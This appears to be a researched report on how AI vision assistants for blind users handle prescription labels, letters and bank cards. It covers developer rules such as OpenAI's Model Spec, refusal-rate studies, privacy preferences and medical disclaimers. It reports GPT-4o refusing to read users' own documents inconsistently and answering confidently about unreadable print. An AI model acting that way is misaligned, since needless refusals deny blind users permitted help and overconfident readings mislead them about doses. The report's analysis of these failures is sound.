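To measure how often misreadings cause harm, researchers would have to keep each photo and answer, as the Cornell group did, and find out what the person did with the answer. They would also need to follow similar people who managed their medicines and mail without AI.

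## What do the developers' rules say about medical and private content?

A pharmacy label gives a patient's name, a drug and a dose, so it is both private and medical. Developers and app makers can each set rules requiring the assistant to refuse, limit or qualify its answers about such content. Someone who hears a refusal is unlikely to be able to tell whose rule caused it.

### Where caution can enter

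The user with the metformin bottle might ask a reading app for the strength and hear "Sorry, I can't help with that," even though the photo is sharp enough to read.

The refusal may come from training. In a document about its privacy safeguards, OpenAI says that it trains its models to decline requests for certain private or sensitive information, including data about individuals that is already public. A model trained this way refuses a request because it resembles others that it learned to decline, rather than by checking a list of banned topics. A request to read one's own prescription may resemble them too.

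Developers also write documents describing how they want their models to behave, and train the models to follow them. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, a long set of principles with sample replies (OpenAI, 2025; 27 October 2025 edition). Anthropic has *Claude's Constitution*, dated 21 January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write there that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

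The app's maker can add its own hidden instructions, as VisionPal's makers did to keep descriptions short. A more cautious company could add "do not read medical or financial documents".

A filter is a separate program that checks the photo, the question or the finished answer and can block any of them. OpenAI says in the Spec that it may block specific requests at the system level, outside the model. Its *Usage policies* (2026) state that it also offers app makers moderation tools for their own products.

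Terms of service bind people and companies, not the model, so they can't directly make it refuse a request. But OpenAI can cut off customers who break its policies, and an app maker who fears this may give the model stricter instructions or add a stricter filter.

When instructions conflict, OpenAI's models are supposed to follow a fixed order of authority. Rules that OpenAI marks "root" come first, then OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines, which context by itself can override. The developer is whoever builds a product on OpenAI's model, such as the maker of a reading app. If the app maker writes "never read out doses" and the user asks for the dose, the model should normally obey the app maker.

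OpenAI says it gives app makers broad latitude because it trusts that those with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive. Competition is a poor check on such rules if users can't tell that the app maker set them.

### Why a refusal doesn't show who refused

OpenAI wants its models to keep the app maker's instructions confidential by default. The models may tell users general facts, such as which model they are using, but not the wording of the instructions. They should also avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. One of OpenAI's reasons is that some detailed policies on dangerous information would reveal that information, though this has little relevance to reading medication labels.

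The Spec does forbid the model from quietly applying an instruction that materially changes the answer in a way that misleads the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, an app maker allows only metric units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should explain that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. OpenAI counts a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation.

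By analogy, a model that is not allowed to read doses should tell the user so and still read the rest of the label. An app maker can avoid this requirement by explicitly marking the instruction as confidential. OpenAI is stricter when a local law requires the omission, and the model must tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

Even when the model says it can't read a letter "for privacy reasons", that may not be why it refused. A filter could return a fixed message with the same wording.

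Even the Cornell researchers who built VisionPal couldn't distinguish the model's behavior from that of OpenAI's service. Ordinary users, who know less, could send ChatGPT a photo of a label that their app didn't read. If ChatGPT read it, the app would be the more likely cause of the failure, but this wouldn't be proof, because the app may use a different model, and the same model may answer differently on a second attempt.

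OpenAI also commits to giving ChatGPT users easy access to "safety-critical information" and transparency about the important rules behind the model's behaviour. It encourages companies that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it.

### Reading text that the user supplies

OpenAI's closest rule to reading a letter aloud is "Comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content". It says the model should carry out limited requests to transform or analyse content that the user "has directly provided", even if it would normally withhold the resulting text. OpenAI's examples are translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting and correcting grammar. Transcribing a photo isn't among them, but a verbatim reading changes the text less than any of these tasks do.

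OpenAI reasons that transforming content the user already has adds little risk, and that many simpler tools could do the job anyway. The second reason applies fully to prescription labels, since an OCR app will read one whatever it says. The first applies less directly to a blind person with a letter they can't read, because hearing it gives them new information. But the sender meant them to have that information, and any sighted neighbour could have read it to them.

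The model must not add disallowed material or fill in missing parts of it. Sexual content involving minors is the only material OpenAI prohibits even when the user supplies the text.

This rule is probably only an exemption from OpenAI's own content bans. OpenAI marks it as root, which taken literally would stop an app maker from forbidding transcription. But OpenAI describes root rules as mostly prohibitive, and the metric example shows that an app maker can narrow what an assistant does. The Spec therefore allows a model to read the label but probably doesn't entitle the user to a reading in every app.

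Some letters include instructions, such as "Private and confidential: do not disclose". Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should treat instructions inside an image as information with no authority, so a model that follows the Spec would read the whole letter aloud, including the notice.

### Medical information and medical advice

On medical, legal and financial matters, OpenAI wants the model to "equip the user with information", include a concise disclaimer, and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In one example, a user asks why they get dizzy when they stand up. The model may explain that a drop in blood pressure is a typical cause and say when to see a doctor, but it may not tell the user, "You have orthostatic hypotension."

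Reading a label is not advice in this sense, because a doctor and a pharmacist have already decided what it should say. But if the assistant shortens "The label says to take one tablet twice a day" to "Take one tablet twice a day", the instruction sounds like the assistant's own.

OpenAI set this rule at the developer level, so an app maker can turn off the disclaimer for everyone who uses the app. A user who asks for no warnings doesn't have the authority to turn it off, at least when the model treats the answer as advice.

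In another root rule of the Spec, OpenAI tells the model to avoid "advice that if improper could result in immediate physical harm". A cautious reader might take this as a ban on reading doses, since a wrong insulin dose could cause such harm. The examples under this rule concern gas leaks, chainsaws and kitchen knives, and OpenAI judges them by the risk and the skill involved. It accepts a recommendation to consult professional guidance as a sufficient reply to a first-time chainsaw user, but marks the same recommendation as unhelpful for someone holding a kitchen knife too loosely.

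An insulin dose may be closer in risk to the chainsaw case. But the user is asking the assistant to read the professional guidance already printed on the box, not to work out a dose. Sending them to a pharmacist without reading it would withhold the kind of guidance that the chainsaw user is told to seek.

Elsewhere, OpenAI's Spec lists "incorrect medication dosages" among errors of execution, which the model should reduce by avoiding mistakes and expressing uncertainty. In the example closest to a reading app, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should reply that it can't read the label clearly and ask for the medicine's name. The Spec marks a flat "I can't answer that" as a violation, along with a guess that the pill is ibuprofen.

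In a second example, a printed document has glare on it, and the model should ask the user to adjust the page or read it out loud. Both sample replies seem to assume a sighted user, since a blind person may be asking because they don't know the medicine's name or can't read the page.

OpenAI also ranks possible answers. A confident correct answer is best, followed by a hedged correct answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong answer. This order doesn't tell the model how sure it must be before it answers. Suppose that no answer scores 0, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −k. If the model is right with probability p, answering is better than staying silent when

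p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (k + 1).

If giving a wrong dose does 20 times as much harm as giving a correct one does good, the model should be more than 95% sure before it gives the dose. For a soup flavour, the harm and the good might be equal, so just over 50% would be enough. OpenAI gives no such numbers, and a chat model may be poor at judging its own accuracy.

Anthropic says it might give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific issues, including medical advice, and that Claude should put them ahead of more general forms of helpfulness. These guidelines should never conflict with the constitution as a whole.

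The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, calls the section on these guidelines "very brief and abstract". One of the few examples he found there was clarifying "where to draw lines on medical, legal, or psychological advice". The boundary between reading a dose and advising on one is such a line. Shany also objects that it is unclear what sources the guidelines draw on and how they rank against one another.

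### Names, addresses and account numbers

OpenAI's privacy rule requires the model to turn down requests for "private or sensitive information about people", including details that anyone could find on the web. In OpenAI's examples, the user wants the model to find something they don't have, such as a mayor's personal phone number or the home addresses and Social Security numbers of a company's employees. Without these examples, the rule could look like a ban on reading other people's letters, and perhaps the user's own.

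Reading a page that the user supplies falls under OpenAI's rule on transforming content. OpenAI's example is a user who uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should make the table, and refusing is a violation. It should also assume the user has permission to share the file. If the model may list a class's phone numbers, it may presumably read a user their own account number, or a relative's name on a shared electricity bill.

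OpenAI's example, an alumni directory, is less sensitive than a passport or a bank card, which a thief could use for fraud. As worded, the rule makes no exception for such documents, but the example doesn't show how OpenAI wants the model to handle them.

The privacy rule and the rule on supplied content are both root rules, so neither outranks the other. The model has to identify which one applies. A model trained to be cautious with account numbers and diagnoses might treat a request to read a letter as a request for someone's private data. This is only a guess, but it could explain some refusals.

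### What the terms of service add

OpenAI's latest usage policies, dated 21 October 2026 and effective from 20 November, prohibit attempts to compromise "the privacy of others", including by distributing people's private information without their authorisation. This prohibition does not cover having one's own bank statement read aloud.

On medical matters, the policies now forbid "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. CTV News reported that the version of 29 October 2025 prohibited any use of the service for such advice without a professional. The new wording puts the duty on whoever builds or offers the tool, although OpenAI doesn't mention this in its summary of the changes. An app that reads out "one tablet twice a day" gives no tailored advice, but it might be doing so if it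 tells a particular patient to double the next dose after missing one.

The policies also ban automating high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, insurance and finance without human review. Paying a bill automatically could count as such an action, though reading it doesn't. If the reviewer is a blind customer, they may rely on the same AI to read the bill.

The terms are a poor guide to a model's behaviour. For example, after the October 2025 update, the betting platform Kalshi posted that ChatGPT would no longer provide health or legal advice. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air, No ChatGPT Health or Legal Information Ban* reports that the claim was false and that OpenAI replied, "Model behavior remains unchanged."

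Such terms also help decide who is liable when something goes wrong. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes disclaimers about legal advice as one way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift liability to users. If the same approach extends to misread labels, the risk falls on blind users, who are the least able to notice the mistake.

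App makers can also warn their users. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, published on 25 September 2023, describes the pilot of Be My AI, which began that March with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers. Be My Eyes told them not to rely on it for health and safety matters such as reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. The warning was about how far to trust a reading, so users could still hear the label and decide what to do, which a refusal would have prevented.

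### Five requests about one bottle

OpenAI's rules on restricted content, privacy and medical advice do not ban an assistant from reading a user their own prescription label. But the appropriate response changes when the user asks for more than the printed words, or when those words are unclear in the photo.

| Request about the metformin bottle | Rule in the Model Spec | Response that fits the rule |
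|---|---|---|
| "Read me the label word for word." | Transforming supplied content | Read all of it, including the name and the dose |
| "Read me my husband's label." | Transforming supplied content | Read it, assuming that the user has permission |
| "What is metformin for?" | Information without regulated advice | Explain its use, with a short disclaimer where appropriate |
| "I missed a tablet. Should I take two now?" | Information without regulated advice | Give general information and suggest asking a pharmacist |
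| "What strength is it?" (the digits are blurred) | Expressing uncertainty | Explain that the strength is unreadable and ask for another photo |

If the label includes directions for a missed dose, the assistant can read those aloud too, because they are part of the text the user supplied.

### Written rules and actual behaviour

OpenAI says in the October 2025 Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a description of current behaviour and partly a target. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published the same day, announced a set of tests to measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec.

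In the Cornell diary study, GPT-4o's refusals to read sensitive text and its confident answers about unreadable print would both break these rules. But the version tested is more than a year older than this edition of the Spec, so the study doesn't show how well newer models follow it.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec twice, on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe no changes to the rules on supplied text, privacy or medical advice, although both revisions also made small unspecified edits. The August revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which could affect what a model should tell someone whose photo it can't read.

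OpenAI has also tried to make its models refuse less bluntly. In September 2025, it replaced the Spec's approach to refusals with "safe completion", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. In March 2026, OpenAI said an updated model, GPT-5.3 Instant, produced fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, but it gave no figures for photographed labels or letters.

Blind users may not get these improvements at the same time as everyone else. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but announced no change at the time for companies that build on its models. A reading app could have kept using GPT-4o after that date, and its users might not have known.

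## Why do assistants refuse to read letters, bills and identity documents?

In the Cornell diary study, GPT-4o abstained on 28 of the 156 requests to read text (17.9%), mostly because it treated the content as sensitive. It abstained on 31 of the other 393 answerable questions (7.9%), and about half of those 31 asked it to identify people or objects.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues don't give an exact number of refusals, meaning abstentions caused by a rule about content. If "mostly" means at least 15 of the 28 abstentions, GPT-4o refused between 10% and 18% of the requests to read text. It probably refused private text more often than that, because participants also asked it to read cooking instructions and nutrition labels, which contain nothing private. The researchers didn't report how many requests concerned private text. For illustration, if a third of them did (52) and all the refusals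 were among those, GPT-4o would have refused between 29% and 54% of the requests to read private text.

The refusals were inconsistent. GPT-4o refused to give one man details from an envelope or letter, but it transcribed in full another man's letter about his salary. It also read out medical labels that included participants' full names. Whether it refused varied with the content, the wording of the request and the photo.

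GPT-4o may have misclassified these requests as attempts to get someone else's private data, though the diary study did not test this. The inconsistent refusals protect little privacy, since GPT-4o read out a salary letter without confirming who was holding it. They also leave users unable to tell in advance whether they will need a sighted person's help.

### Bank cards, cheques and passports

Much less is known about particular kinds of document. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Sharma, Ide and colleagues interviewed 21 blind and low-vision Americans who already used generative AI (*Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*, 2025). One participant used Seeing AI to read the numbers on an old and a new debit card, so as not to throw away the wrong one. Another had Be My Eyes' AI read a handwritten cheque because he needed the memo line, though he knew this might expose his bank details.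 A third scanned a bank statement and wondered whether the tool was saving his account number.

One woman sometimes has to prove her identity by holding up her ID on a video call. She uses Seeing AI to check that the page looks right.

These accounts show that apps read cards and cheques at least some of the time. The interviews were about privacy, and people may not have mentioned refusals, so the accounts don't show how often apps refuse. Several of the successes involved Seeing AI, which can read text with ordinary OCR, so they may not be evidence about vision-language models. The researchers' list of documents that participants had read with AI does not include a passport.

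Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) counted refusals in *MultiPriv*, which tested more than 50 vision-language models on private images, including identity documents, medical records and financial accounts. The models had to extract a private detail from an image or link details from several images to one person, for example by working out whether two pictures showed the same individual. On average, they refused 2.7% of the extraction tasks and between 4% and 11% of the linking tasks, depending on the type.

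The 2.7% figure may be a poor guide to the assistants that blind people use, because most of the models were open ones and some of those refused almost nothing. The open models Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 refused 1% or less of the linking tasks, while GPT-4o refused 39% and GPT-5 about 45%. GPT-5's refusal rate rose from 30% to 68% when the researchers raised its reasoning effort, a setting for how much it works through a problem before answering.

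Sun and colleagues also found that models protected people's bodily and social traits more than their identity details. An assistant might therefore be more likely to read a passport number aloud than to describe the face in the passport photo, though the study did not compare these two requests.

They consider the low refusal rates a weakness. In their scoring, a model that extracts a private detail correctly counts as a greater risk than one that refuses, but a blind cardholder needs the model to extract that detail. A developer who trained a model only to lower its risk score would make it worse at reading people their own cards. To separate justified refusals from unjustified ones, a test would also need requests from people reading their own documents.

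The BIV-Priv-Seg photo collection would suit such a test better. It holds 1,028 photos that blind and low-vision people took of 16 kinds of private object, using props such as a fake credit card. The 16 kinds include bank statements, bills and prescriptions, but not passports or identity cards. *Beyond Blanket Masking* (Murrugarra-LLerena, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used the collection to test a way of hiding private details, so its results include no refusal rates.

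Developers of visual interpretation apps advise users in their privacy policies not to photograph personally identifiable information. Anyone who followed this advice could not use the apps to read most official letters, because they begin with a name and address.

### Does a refusal protect anyone?

A developer might want an assistant to refuse to read a bank card because the assistant cannot tell whether the user owns the card or stole it. But a sighted thief can read the card without help, and any thief can use an OCR program.

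Refusing makes sense only if the harm it prevents is greater than the trouble it causes honest users:

q × s × H > (1 − q) × C

Here q is the share of requests that come from thieves, s is the share of those thieves whom a refusal would stop, H is the harm each stopped thief would have done, and C is the burden a refusal places on an honest user. Suppose that one request in 1,000 comes from a thief and that a refusal stops one thief in 100. For refusing to do more good than harm, H would have to be more than about 100,000 times C. If a refusal takes $5 worth of an honest user's time and trouble, each thief stopped would have to be one who would have done about $500,000 of harm. These inputs are guesses, but s must be very small, because a thief who can see can read the card without the assistant.

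A more realistic worry is someone with thousands of stolen photos. OCR could extract the numbers, but a vision-language model could also work out which card, address and face belong to the same person. Sun and colleagues designed MultiPriv around this danger, which they distinguish from extracting details from a record that already links them. A letter with the recipient's name at the top is such a record. The danger is a good reason to refuse to link strangers' details across images, but it isn't a reason to refuse to read someone a letter.

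Letters also name other people. A hospital letter may concern the recipient's child, and a bank may write about a joint account. The sender expects the recipient to read those names, and a sighted recipient would.

A letter addressed to someone else in the household is a harder case. A sighted person sees the name and leaves the envelope closed. If the assistant won't read names and addresses, a blind person may open a flatmate's letter to find out whose it is. One of Sharma and colleagues' participants, who sorts his mail with Seeing AI, pointed out that a letter might contain something very private without his knowing it.

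The people named in a letter have reason to object if a copy goes to a technology company without their agreement. This matters most at work. One interviewee reviewed documents to decide who was eligible for benefits. Another kept student records and grades out of Gemini, and a third, who worked in finance, said he would ask his boss before using AI on confidential papers. All three faced the question of where the data may go, which a user or employer has to settle before anyone takes the photo.

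Bystanders may also overhear an account number or a diagnosis. This risk affects blind people more because sighted people can read silently. But the user can put on headphones or wait, and usually knows better than the assistant whether anyone is nearby. About 66% of the diary entries came from homes, and a blanket refusal would deny people a reading there too, even if they live alone.

A cloud-based assistant has already sent the photo to the company before it refuses to read it. Refusing keeps the text out of the reply, and perhaps out of an easily searched transcript, but anyone who obtained the photo could still read it. A refusal may also spread the document further. If the user tries a second app and then calls a volunteer, at least two companies have received the letter and a stranger has read it.

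A photo can also include private papers by accident, such as a bank letter lying behind a soup tin. A user who asked about the soup loses nothing if the assistant leaves out the letter's contents. The assistant has less reason to withhold them when the user holds up the same letter and asks what it says.

### Who reads it instead?

Someone who gets a refusal still needs to know what is in the letter, and often the only alternative is to ask a sighted person. One woman in Sharma and colleagues' study said she would read tax documents with Be My AI or Seeing AI at night, because she didn't want to wake her family and wouldn't show confidential papers to a Be My Eyes volunteer. She trusted AI less than her family but more than the volunteers. Another participant used AI for utility bills because he didn't want to share every detail with his family.

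Medical documents can be even more awkward. Before she had AI, one woman would have called her sister about her mammogram report, and her sister would have asked her own husband or brother-in-law. Otherwise, she would have made another appointment. With Be My AI and ChatGPT, she could go through the report alone, and she liked keeping it private.

Another participant used AI to read a pregnancy test for the same reason. The AI read the test as positive several times and then, after more photos, as negative. The participant was relieved, but the account doesn't show which result was right. A sighted friend might have settled the question at once, but would then have known about the test.

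Some participants preferred human help to AI for personal documents. One took medical records only to family or to Aira's agents, who work under confidentiality agreements. Another was choosy even with Aira. She preferred to call her mother or father and used Seeing AI as a last resort. A man who preferred a bonded volunteer for his credit card still used AI for a cheque when he didn't want to bother anyone.

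In an earlier survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 75 of the 76 users who gave opinions of Be My AI were positive about it. One user called it "another layer of dignity" because it let blind people do tasks that normally require sighted help. When the assistant refuses to read a letter, the user loses that independence for a task they may especially want to do alone.

Having to ask someone else also means losing privacy. A relative who reads a blind person's bank statement learns what that person earns and spends. The person may put off asking for that reason, and then miss a deadline. A count of refusals includes none of these harms, and it treats an unread birthday card the same as an unread eviction notice.

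### What users prefer

The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) asked people who used AI to turn pictures into text whether they would want AI or a human to read sensitive information. It asked about two situations, one in which the tool neither saved nor shared the images and one in which it shared them with a technology company. Hanuschock and Silverman compare disabled and nondisabled users, while AFB's *Privacy Concerns* gives separate figures for blind or low-vision users and sighted users.

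| Users | Prefer AI if images are neither saved nor shared | Prefer AI if a technology company receives the images |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 60% | 17% |
| Nondisabled | 60% | 28% |
| Blind or low-vision | 60% | 16% |
| Sighted, disabled or not | 55% | 21% |

(The first column isn't quite consistent. The blind and sighted groups together would average about 57%, not 60%.)

Nearly three-quarters of the blind and low-vision users who would have chosen AI without sharing rejected it with sharing, if everyone who accepted it with sharing also accepted it without. Hanuschock and Silverman cite this result as evidence against the common assumption that disabled people will trade privacy for access.

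Disabled users may have more to lose from sharing personal information. One participant in Sharma and colleagues' study wouldn't let an AI process photos from an expensive restaurant because he feared someone might use them to take away his disability benefits. One AFB respondent worried about AI "gleaning" a bank statement, but another thought everyone's data was already exposed and worried more about hallucinations.

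These were answers to a hypothetical question, and people may behave differently when they have a real bill to read. The choice also depends on who the human reader is, as the woman with the tax documents showed. Even so, the answers give little support to refusals. Respondents objected to a company having the image, but when a cloud assistant refuses, the company still has the image and the user also has to show the document to a human reader.

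AFB also asked its wider sample to compare the privacy of AI and humans. 55% thought AI was less private, 29% thought the two were equal, and 16% thought AI was more private. If a technical support request involved something like an account number, 75% of disabled participants would prefer a human. This last result doesn't fully apply to reading mail, because a support agent at the user's own bank can probably see the account already, while a neighbour reading a bank letter learns something new.

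Garg and colleagues at UC Irvine distinguished personal privacy from data privacy in their March 2025 survey of 86 blind and low-vision AI users. When personal privacy mattered most, 48 respondents (55.8%) said they would mostly or almost always use only AI. Their main concerns included embarrassment at discussing personal matters with people. When data privacy mattered most, 40 (46.5%) said they would mostly rely on humans.

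The survey was about identifying products, so the results may not apply fully to letters, but the reasons people gave would. "If I ask a human, someone will know," one respondent said. Another said that one person can pass information on to only so many others, while AI gives more companies access to it. A third described choosing between a service that stores the photo and a person who could be copying down the details as a "catch-22".

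A remote human reader doesn't necessarily avoid the data problem. In an email to users, Be My Eyes said the data it holds includes the photos they send to Be My AI, the descriptions of those photos, and videos of calls with volunteers. It stores the videos mainly for quality, safety and improving its services. A user who chooses a volunteer for privacy may therefore have the letter both seen by a stranger and recorded. Only a reader in the same room, without a camera, clearly avoids the recording.

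### Keeping the photo on the phone

On-device processing comes closest to meeting the condition under which most AFB respondents preferred AI, as long as the phone doesn't back up the photo. It addresses the objection about storage and protects the other people named in a letter.

Running the model on the phone doesn't prevent every refusal. A filter on the company's servers can no longer block the answer, but a model trained to decline private text can still do so. Bystanders can still overhear the answer. A model small enough for a phone may also misread more than a larger one, so a user might gain privacy but lose accuracy.

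One of Sharma and colleagues' participants wanted to keep documents out of the cloud, or at least to be told that the service used industry-standard encryption. The two options offer very different protection. Encryption can stop outsiders from reading a photo on its way to the company or in storage, but in an ordinary cloud service the company has to decrypt the photo before its model can read it.

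Deleting photos quickly limits how many a break-in can expose. If a user photographs one private letter a day and the company deletes each photo after 72 hours, a thief who breaks in finds about three letters, compared with 365 if the company keeps photos for a year. Deletion doesn't stop anyone from seeing a letter during those first three days, and the user has no practical way to check that the company has deleted the photos.

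Some people take their own precautions. One interview participant routinely deleted content as soon as he finished a task. Another uploaded documents in several rounds so that a single leak would be less likely to reveal everything. But an assistant given only the second page of a bill may be unable to identify which account the amount belongs to. Splitting a document also offers less protection if all the pages are stored under the same user's name.

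Software could instead hide the riskiest details before the photo leaves the phone. Murrugarra-LLerena and colleagues built FiG-Priv, a system that could do this. It finds the private object in the photo, turns it upright and reads its text with OCR and a vision-language model. It then sorts each piece of text by type, such as a name or an account number, and blacks out the types that carry a high risk of identity theft.

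The researchers estimated those risks from 5,906 news stories about identity theft. They built a network with an arrow from one type of personal detail to another if exposing the first led to exposure of the second. They then scored each type using financial losses and PageRank, an algorithm originally used to rank web pages. Names, addresses and Social Security numbers scored particularly high. A stolen address, for example, can lead a thief to someone's mail, which contains further details.

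Compared with blacking out the whole object, FiG-Priv's masking kept 26% more of the image visible, and three small open models classified 11% more questions as answerable. Human raters scored it slightly lower, at 3.9 out of 5 versus 4.2, and it sometimes missed private text, including a name in a letter. The researchers also chose only questions, such as what type of form a financial statement was, that didn't require high-risk details.

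Blind people often need the high-risk details themselves. They may want the name on an envelope to find out whose it is, or the account number to pay a bill. FiG-Priv scores these details by how dangerous it would be for a stranger to learn them, but here the person learning them is the one holding the letter. The system also masks diagnoses, and its researchers list the name of the medicine as a private field on a doctor's prescription.

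## What do medical disclaimers and hedges do for someone who cannot see the label?

An assistant that agrees to read a medicine label may still add warnings. Some are disclaimers, such as "I'm not a doctor, please ask your pharmacist", which stay the same however well the model read the text. Others are hedges, which mark a particular statement as uncertain. A sighted person can skim past a disclaimer or reread a hedged word on the label. A blind person has to listen to both, and only the hedge helps them decide which part of the label to check.

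### Four requests about one bottle

The user with the metformin bottle might ask an assistant to read the label, explain a term on it, confirm that it is the right bottle, or advise whether to take a tablet now. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), a diary study with 60 entries, also separates such questions, with identification, verification and advice among its seven categories.

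| Request | How the answer can go wrong | What a medical disclaimer adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Read me the label." | The model misreads the print | Nothing about the print |
| "What does 'extended-release' mean?" | The model has its facts wrong, or they don't apply to this patient | A reason to check important facts |
| "Is this my metformin?" | The model misreads the name, or the user owns two such bottles | Nothing about the name |
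| "Should I take one now?" | The answer depends on facts that aren't on the label | A relevant warning, and someone to ask |

Reading a label takes no medical training, and even a doctor couldn't make out the strength in a badly blurred photo. "I'm not a doctor" is irrelevant when someone wants the printed words. The disclaimer fits the last request much better, because the answer depends on when the user took the previous tablet, what else they take and how well their kidneys work, all of which a pharmacist can ask about.

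To confirm that a bottle holds the right medicine, an assistant may need to read both the full name and the strength. Some blind people identify their medicines by touch. *Assistive technology use in domestic activities by people who are blind* (2023) describes a participant who used raised stickers called bump dots to tell day medicines from night ones. If a dot falls off, the user may want only a yes or no to whether a bottle is metformin. But metronidazole, an antibiotic, starts with the same three letters, and the rest of the name may be round the side of the bottle. The user may also have an old bottle of 500 mg metformin tablets and a new one of 1,000 mg tablets. "Yes, this is metformin" would be true of both and could still lead to the wrong dose.

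Advice about a dose depends on a correct reading of the label. Suppose the assistant misreads 500 mg as 850 mg, advises the user about taking a tablet, and adds that they should check with a pharmacist. If the user tells the pharmacist the tablets are 850 mg, the pharmacist may start from the same wrong number.

### Why a hedge gives the listener something to check

If the assistant says "the strength may be 10 or 100 mg", the listener knows which field is uncertain and what the two possible values are. They can turn the bottle and take another photo, or ask the pharmacist one short question. If the assistant only says "please check with your pharmacist", they would have to check all eight fields on the label to be safe, and most people would probably check none.

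A warning is also more informative if it occurs more often with wrong readings than with right ones. In terms of the odds that a reading is wrong,

odds(wrong, given a warning) = odds(wrong) × P(warning | wrong) / P(warning | right).

If an assistant adds the same disclaimer to every reading, the disclaimer doesn't change the odds that a reading is wrong. Hedges can be more informative if the assistant uses them selectively. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it misreads 10% of medication strengths, and that it hedges on 60% of the wrong readings and 5% of the right ones. A hedged reading would then have a 57% chance of being wrong, and an unhedged one about 4.5%. A real assistant may do much worse. If it hedges on right and wrong readings equally often, its hedges are as uninformative as the disclaimer. In the Cornell diary study, GPT-4o gave confident answers about unreadable print,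 which suggests that it hedged too seldom when a hedge was needed.

Developers can base caution on a measurement instead of the model's choice of words. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes a phone-based reader that, as of 29 October 2026, rejected any photo with an OCR confidence score below 0.87 and asked for a new one. After the model had listed the medicines, the software compared each dose with the numbers near that medicine's name in the OCR text. The confidence score depended on how well the software had read the page, not on whether the page was medical, but it covered the whole photo, so the user could not tell from it which line was at fault.

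*An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) describes an app for handwritten prescriptions in Bangladesh that withholds its "Good to go" message if even one line is unreadable. The app still accepted a syrup called Napa as a morphine solution and then gave three false warnings about interactions with morphine. In a separate test, it wrongly accepted 2 of 89 lines.

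When its confidence was lower, the app suggested a name and asked the user to confirm it. The paper's author rejected 18 of 28 suggestions but accepted Relaxo, a brand of dantrolene, when the line actually read "Rolac 25", a brand of ketorolac. A blind user could not check the suggestion against the page, so "Is it Relaxo?" would help only if they already knew what the doctor had prescribed. The app also produced many warnings about minor interactions, which the paper lists as a source of alert fatigue. An assistant that hedged every field could have the same effect.

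### How common are medical disclaimers?

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested language models and vision-language models on 500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays, photos of skin conditions and written medical questions. They submitted each item to every model three times between 27 February and 12 April 2025, then searched the answers for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

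Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to written questions from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. For images, the reported average disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models.

The years refer to when the models were released, since the researchers ran all the tests within seven weeks. *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, as the journal version is titled, therefore compares generations of models instead of following them over time. Only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, represents 2022. The reported decline of 8.1 percentage points a year matches a straight line fitted to only the four yearly averages.

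The 1.05% figure for images doesn't fit the paper's results for individual models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only for 3.1% of skin photos. But Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers in 26.9% of its answers about mammograms, 68.8% about chest X-rays and 26.0% about skin photos. If the four 2025 models and the three types of image count equally, the average is about 10%, which is still lower than the earlier 19.6% but much higher than 1.05%.

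Disclaimers were already rare in answers to questions about medication safety and drug interactions. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one in 0.3% of these answers, compared with 80.7% for mental health. None of the 2023 or 2025 models gave any, and the average across all years was 2.5%. The study therefore gives little reason to think that people asking about medicines used to hear many more disclaimers of this kind. It doesn't cover label reading directly, because none of the images was a medicine label. The researchers also used the developers' programming interfaces, and an app may add its own warnings.

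They did not count "I suggest you consult your physician" as a disclaimer, because it doesn't state the model's limits. But for someone waiting to hear a dose, this advice takes as long to listen to as a disclaimer and gives no more information about what is printed on the label.

Three other studies reported much higher figures. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) counted advice to see a professional as well as statements of the model's limits. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also counted such advice, in answers about low back pain. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (June 2026) tested older models on hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy and counted statements that the model could not give formal medical advice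 or a diagnosis.

| Study | Models | Material | Answers with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reis | Four models, queried 5 July 2025 | 227 patients' written queries | 97% advised seeing a professional |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten models, tested November 2025 | 25 written questions | 82.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same ten models | Five difficult cases with scans | 28% |
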